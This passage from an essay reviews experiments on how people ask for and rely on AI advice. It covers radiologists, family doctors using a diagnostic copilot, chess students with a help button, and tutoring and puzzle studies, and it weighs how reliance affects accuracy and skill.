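The agreement and accuracy figures together give an estimate of how well the radiologists chose when to disagree with the AI. Those who saw its findings at once disagreed with it on 9% of findings and were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, so they must have been wrong in about 6 of every 9 disagreements (67%). Those who gave their own reading first disagreed on 11% and were 4 points less accurate, so they were wrong in about 7.5 of every 11 (68%). Reading the X-ray first made the radiologists disagree more, but it seems not to have made them better at choosing when to disagree. These estimates are rough because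 they use rounded percentages. Experts also often disagree about such X-rays, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible.

After giving a first reading, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 decisions, including about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. By contrast, the online participants in the face-matching experiment switched 59% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them. An answer-first design may therefore protect experts from bad advice mainly by leading them to disregard advice in general.

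Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, although individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. The group that read first still felt slowed down, rating the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also rated the work as more demanding and frustrating (4.4 compared with 3.8), but that difference could be due to chance.

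The radiologists seem to have been more careful when a mistake could be dangerous. When the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). When the finding was less urgent, the group that saw the AI's advice at once reported it 76% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but the result fits the theory that people check advice more when more is at stake.

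### Advice throughout a consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain each carried out 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In a random selection of these, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and kept a changing list of possible diagnoses on the screen, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the rest, the doctors worked alone. They could not look anything up in either condition. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each.

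| | No AI | AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among those submitted | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| First diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Average length of consultation | 329 seconds | 364 seconds |

The AI significantly improved the first of these measures. The doctors' leading diagnosis also improved, but that improvement could be due to chance.

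The third row shows the study's test of over-reliance. The assistant also ran hidden from doctors during the consultations without AI, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistake on their own. They did so in 38.8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The rate was 17 percentage points higher when doctors saw the wrong suggestion, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8. The AI was wrong in only 98 consultations, too few to tell whether over-reliance was a serious problem or didn't occur.

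Other counts in the study suggest that wrong AI advice led some doctors away from correct diagnoses they would otherwise have made. With the AI visible, 79 first diagnoses were right, and 73 of these matched a correct suggestion. Doctors were therefore right in at most 6 of the 51 consultations where the AI was wrong, or 12%. The same calculation for doctors working alone gives 14 out of 47, or 30%. These numbers are small and come from only 13 doctors.

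The AI appeared to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points, while lowering it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. The researchers defined hard cases as those that unaided doctors in this study got wrong. Some of those doctors will have been unlucky, so the 44-point gain overstates the AI's benefit on hard cases. If the AI does help more with hard cases, doctors might do better with on-demand advice, provided they could tell which cases were hard, but the study had no on-demand condition to test this.

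The study also calls for caution because the researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. Garg and colleagues found that 74% of trials run by a system's developers succeeded, compared with 28% of other trials. The consultations took place in April and May 2025, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

### Why clinicians may respond differently from online participants

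Having to ask for advice looks worse in hospitals and clinics than in online experiments with faces or films, possibly because much clinical decision support exists to catch omissions. A doctor who has forgotten that a patient needs a blood test has no reason to ask for advice, whereas participants in an online experiment always know there is a question to answer. Diagnostic puzzles are more like the online tasks because the doctor already knows that something needs explaining.

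Clinicians also have established routines. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes extra effort, just as returning to a task after an interruption does. An online participant matching faces for the first time has no such routine to disrupt, and is probably less confident in a first answer. Experts may therefore be better at resisting wrong advice, but also ignore more advice that would have helped them.

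A busy doctor might skip advice that takes effort to get, or accept whatever is already on the screen, because time spent getting or checking advice leaves less for the next patient. In the experiment with alien patients, having to answer before seeing the advice slowed people much more under time pressure, and clinicians work under time pressure all day. In the primary-care simulation, the AI seemed to help less when doctors had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could easily be chance. Most online experiments last less than an hour, which is too short to show alert fatigue that can build up over months.

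The experiments with experts also leave out some of these pressures. The veterinary radiologists knew their answers would not affect any animal's treatment, and they saw one image of each dog without its medical history. The family doctors took part from home, in a quiet room, with no patients waiting.

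## Studies over weeks: easy access, habits of asking and unaided skill

Easy access to answers can affect how well people decide without them. People who ask for an answer miss the practice of finding it, and an experiment lasting less than an hour may be too short to show the effect. In a twelve-week experiment, chess students who could ask an AI for the best move did so increasingly often, and learned less than half as much as students who couldn't ask. The students who could ask also saw more answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing when to get help from the effect of getting more help. Shorter experiments with a textbook and logic puzzles had mixed results.

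### Twelve weeks with a help button

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) reported the chess experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. They recruited 216 chess club members, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The students had all trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They earned $10 for taking part and could win bonuses of up to $150.

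The students trained at home against a chess engine matched to their level. The app alerted them when a position offered an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it to them with an explanation. Some students, chosen at random, could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

| | Alerts only | Alerts and help button |
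|---|---|---|
| Improvement over 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |
| Requests per game in the first week | – | about 5 |
| Requests per game in the last week | – | about 11 |

Poulidis gives these figures in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Students with the button played better during training, although the others eventually caught up. In tests without help, the students who had trained with the button did worse. They still did worse when the researchers tested the students again weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

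Everyone in the study received alerts, and one group also had the button. The researchers say this on the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, and Poulidis and Bastani both give the same account elsewhere. Press reports disagree about what the two groups received, and PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* wrongly says that both had the same overall amount of help and differed only in when they could get it.

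The button therefore changed three things at once: students could choose when to get help, they got more of it, and the extra help showed them the answer, whereas an alert only prompted them to look for one. To isolate the effect of choice, the experiment would have needed another group that saw as many revealed moves at times picked by the app. If that group had also learned little, the cause would be seeing the answers.

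Students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many told the researchers that using it made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this would have cut the improvement from 64% to about 49%. That accounts for a little under half of the gap, and probably less, since extra practice usually brings diminishing returns. So most of the gap must come from students learning less in each game.

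Poulidis attributes much of the difference between the groups to requests for AI advice in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea that people learn by struggling with problems they can just about solve. But the students chose when to ask, so this finding is less secure than the comparison between the groups.

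Both groups improved at chess, so these results don't show that the AI made anyone worse. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than students who did not take part. Those students may have been less keen to improve, so the comparison doesn't prove that training with the button was better than no training.

### Why requests doubled

Requests more than doubled, but a change in effort can't explain the increase, because pressing the button was as easy in the last week as in the first. Students may have formed a habit, much as people in the experiment by Yu and colleagues were more likely to choose AI after using it earlier in the same session. Another possibility is that the app judged students' level partly from games played with help, so they faced stronger opponents and needed more help to keep up.

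Many students kept asking for tips even though they recognised that it was bad for their chess. When asked what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of those with the button chose to have no tips at all, which was the most popular answer.

That preference is strange if people ask only when the benefit outweighs the effort of asking, because someone who doesn't want help can leave the button alone. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) offers an explanation. In its economic model, a researcher can use AI to succeed at a project now but learns nothing from doing so. If immediate success is tempting and self-control takes effort, having AI available can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it, because they have to keep resisting it. On-demand advice could therefore take mental effort that request rates don't measure. In some conditions, though,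 the model predicts that AI leads the researcher to acquire more skill.

Chess students who were more motivated, judged by their weekly hours of chess before the experiment, lost less from having the button, but they still learned less than similar students without it. Greater skill at chess did not reduce the loss.

### Asking for feedback after a win or a loss

Chess players can also consult an AI after a game, when it can no longer find their moves for them. Lichess, a free chess website, offers an analysis that rates every move and shows the best one available. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, examined 403,010 games that 52,251 people played there against computer opponents. They chose these games because Lichess shows whether someone has analysed a game but not who did, and against a computer it was almost certainly the human player.

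Players sought feedback on 21% of their wins and 11% of their losses. Feedback is free and equally available after both, so the difference must come from how players feel about it or what they expect to learn. Riedl and Bogert suggest that people avoid feedback that threatens their self-image. Some players may also already know which mistake lost them the game.

In an earlier version of *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert concluded that feedback on losses improved later play and feedback on wins made it worse. That would mean players mostly asked for feedback when it harmed their play. But both associations were tiny. In the current version, each analysed loss goes with an accuracy score 0.05 points higher in later games, and each analysed win with a score 0.05 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100 where the average game scores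 88.

Riedl and Bogert no longer believe that the feedback caused even this. A player determined to improve will probably study more losses, but also practise more, read more and concentrate harder. To remove the effect of motivation, they used two influences on the use of feedback that should be unrelated to how keen a player was at the time: whether the player had already discovered the feature, and how many games other people analysed that day, which would fall if the website had technical problems. After this correction, feedback on either wins or losses had no effect on later play.

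The correction may also not fully remove the effect of motivation, since starting to take chess more seriously may lead players to discover the feature. A similar correction, using different influences, changed the estimate of players' attitude to analysing losses from a strong reluctance to a slight preference, so the conclusions depend heavily on the method.

Records like these are good evidence of when people ask, since they cover years of ordinary behaviour outside an experiment, but they can't show what the same players would have learned without the feedback. So they don't support the claim in the current version that access to AI widens the gap between strong and weak players. Stronger players were more likely to analyse their losses, and their play improved more with each game analysed. But if the feedback had no effect on learning, the gap would have widened just as much without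 it.

### What the help gives away

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment in which high-school students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to guide them instead of simply giving answers, or without AI. Compared with students without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Those with the guiding version did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam. So access to a chatbot did not have to harm learning, as long as students still did the work themselves.

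This may explain why easy access did no harm in the experiment reported in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025). The researchers gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook, then tested them without the book or any AI. Some students had an AI tutor throughout, others could use it only after reading alone for 10 minutes, and a third group had only the book. The tutor could explain the text, but students still had to understand and remember it.

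Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the initial lock would improve learning by making students read first. It seems to have done the opposite.

| | Tutor open throughout | Tutor locked for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Test score compared with book only (standard deviations) | +0.34 | +0.13 |
| Reading before the first question to the tutor | 5.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Questions to the tutor | 6.1 | 7.0 |

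Only the students with unlimited access did significantly better than those with just the book. The difference between the two tutor groups could be due to chance (p = 0.066), so the safest conclusion is that the lock didn't provide the benefit the researchers expected. The lock also shortened the time with the tutor from 25 minutes to 15, so this experiment, like the chess one, can't separate the effect of when help is available from the effect of how much is available.

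Students with unlimited access read for almost six minutes by choice, then asked more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor opened. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the first group could clear up confusion as it arose, while the second had to save their questions. The lock also delayed help for students who had got stuck on the first page.

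On average, the students thought it best to read for about 16 minutes before turning to a tutor. Those who had to wait gained less than the others but became about as confident in their test results. How worthwhile an effort feels may therefore be a poor guide to how much people have learned.

Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that tutors should limit requests or add delays, such as a 30-second wait for a hint. The chess experiment tested neither. A short wait for each answer might work better than a single lock at the start, because students could use each wait to think. But people can also sit idle, as most seem to have done while waiting for a slow chatbot in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

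### Hints with a price

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found no sign that hints revealing very little protected learning. Their 132 participants solved puzzles by using logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again for 8 minutes. Those with access could ask the AI once per puzzle. It revealed the position of one object to some people and three objects to others, and it was always right.

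Each solved puzzle earned one point, or 0.8 if the person had asked for a hint. A hint was therefore worth its price only if

$$0.8 \times p_{hint} > p_{alone}$$

where the two terms are the chances of solving the puzzle with and without the hint. Someone who would solve 40% of the puzzles alone had to reach 50% with hints to break even. Someone who would solve 80% had to reach 100%. Leaving aside any time saved, the price discouraged strong solvers much more than weak ones, because those who failed a puzzle paid nothing for the hint.

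Weaker solvers asked more often and sooner. Among people whose AI revealed three positions, the weaker half asked on 37% of puzzles and the stronger half on 22%. This fits the trade-off theory, although the pricing probably contributed.

In the last 8 minutes, people who had been able to get three positions did about as well on average as people who had never had AI. Those who had been able to get only one did worse, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that a one-position hint interrupted people's reasoning without saving them much work. Some of these hints repeated what was already in the clues. People still paid for one-position hints on about a fifth of the puzzles.

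Wu and colleagues also found that the 24 people who asked for hints most often did worse afterwards than people who had started out equally good and never asked. The frequent askers placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. But the researchers matched people only on their performance in the first 8 minutes. Someone who was tired or losing interest by the middle of the session might both ask for more hints and do badly at the end.

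The researchers conclude that the more generous hints widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. By the end, the stronger half of that group placed 2.6 more objects per minute than the weaker half, compared with 1.5 more among people without AI. The evidence is weak because they tested each gap separately, not whether one was larger than the other. More suggestively, weaker solvers with the generous hints were slightly more inclined than strong ones to think they had found a strategy. If help makes people overrate themselves, they may not notice that they are learning less.

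### How lost practice could change later decisions

If people who rely on easy answers become less skilled, they could also use advice differently. Suppose Frank earns $1 for each right answer and has an AI that is right 90% of the time. He accepts all its right answers and corrects every wrong one he spots. The table compares Frank now with how he might be after a year of asking the AI about everything.

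| | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong advice he corrects | 50% | 20% |
| Right with advice | 95% | 92% |
| Value of asking | 15 cents | 27 cents |

Frank now over-relies on 80% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 50%, and he is less accurate with advice than he used to be. But he gains more from asking than before, because his accuracy has fallen even faster without advice. He therefore has more reason to ask, which gives him even less practice. The problem is hard to notice because the AI is so often right that failing to spot its mistakes lowers his accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

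An obstacle to getting advice would work better early than late. Suppose asking took enough effort that Frank would pay 20 cents to avoid it. He would work alone if this obstacle were added now, but he would still ask if it were added a year later. Working alone would keep him in practice, but his accuracy would be 80% instead of 95% in the meantime. A student might reasonably accept the extra mistakes, but if a doctor did so, patients would bear the consequences.

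This account of how lost skill leads to more reliance is an inference, but there is evidence for parts of it. The best evidence concerns practice. Besides the chess and maths experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After about 10 minutes of help with tasks such as arithmetic, people who lost access to the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. However, suddenly losing the help might have disrupted their work for a few minutes without affecting their skill.

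Evidence from ordinary study is less consistent. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, conclude from ten years of records that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. Other changes over those years could have contributed. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on a university course on mathematical proofs in which randomly chosen students got AI tools earlier than their classmates. Those students did better on homework and no differently on the next exam. Most of this research concerns people who are still learning. Failing to gain a skill is different from losing one, and experienced professionals may keep theirs for longer.

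It is also uncertain whether weaker people ask more. In the proofs course, students with less confidence in their abilities used the AI tools more once everyone had them, and those who sent the chatbot more messages got lower marks on the next exam. The puzzle experiment also suggests that weaker people ask more. But strong chess students also pressed the button more often than was good for them, and on Lichess the stronger players were more likely to study their losses.

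The long studies provide no evidence on whether people with less practice are worse at spotting wrong advice, because the help in them was meant to be followed. Shaw and Nave found a link between intelligence scores and rejecting wrong answers, but it reflects differences between people rather than a change in anyone's skill. Skill doesn't always improve the use of advice. Chen (2026) describes an experiment on educational decisions in which expertise made working with AI less effective. Riedl and Bogert cite research in which weaker chess players often ignored good advice because they were overconfident, so people who lose skill could rely on advice too little rather than too much. The effect may depend largely on whether people realise their skill has changed. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes research in which workers gained most from AI when they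 understood their own strengths and limits.

To test the missing step, the researchers could have shown both groups the same positions after the twelve weeks of the chess experiment, with suggested moves, some of them bad. If the students who had trained with the button accepted more of the bad moves but no more of the good ones, easy access would have made them worse at judging advice as well as at playing chess.
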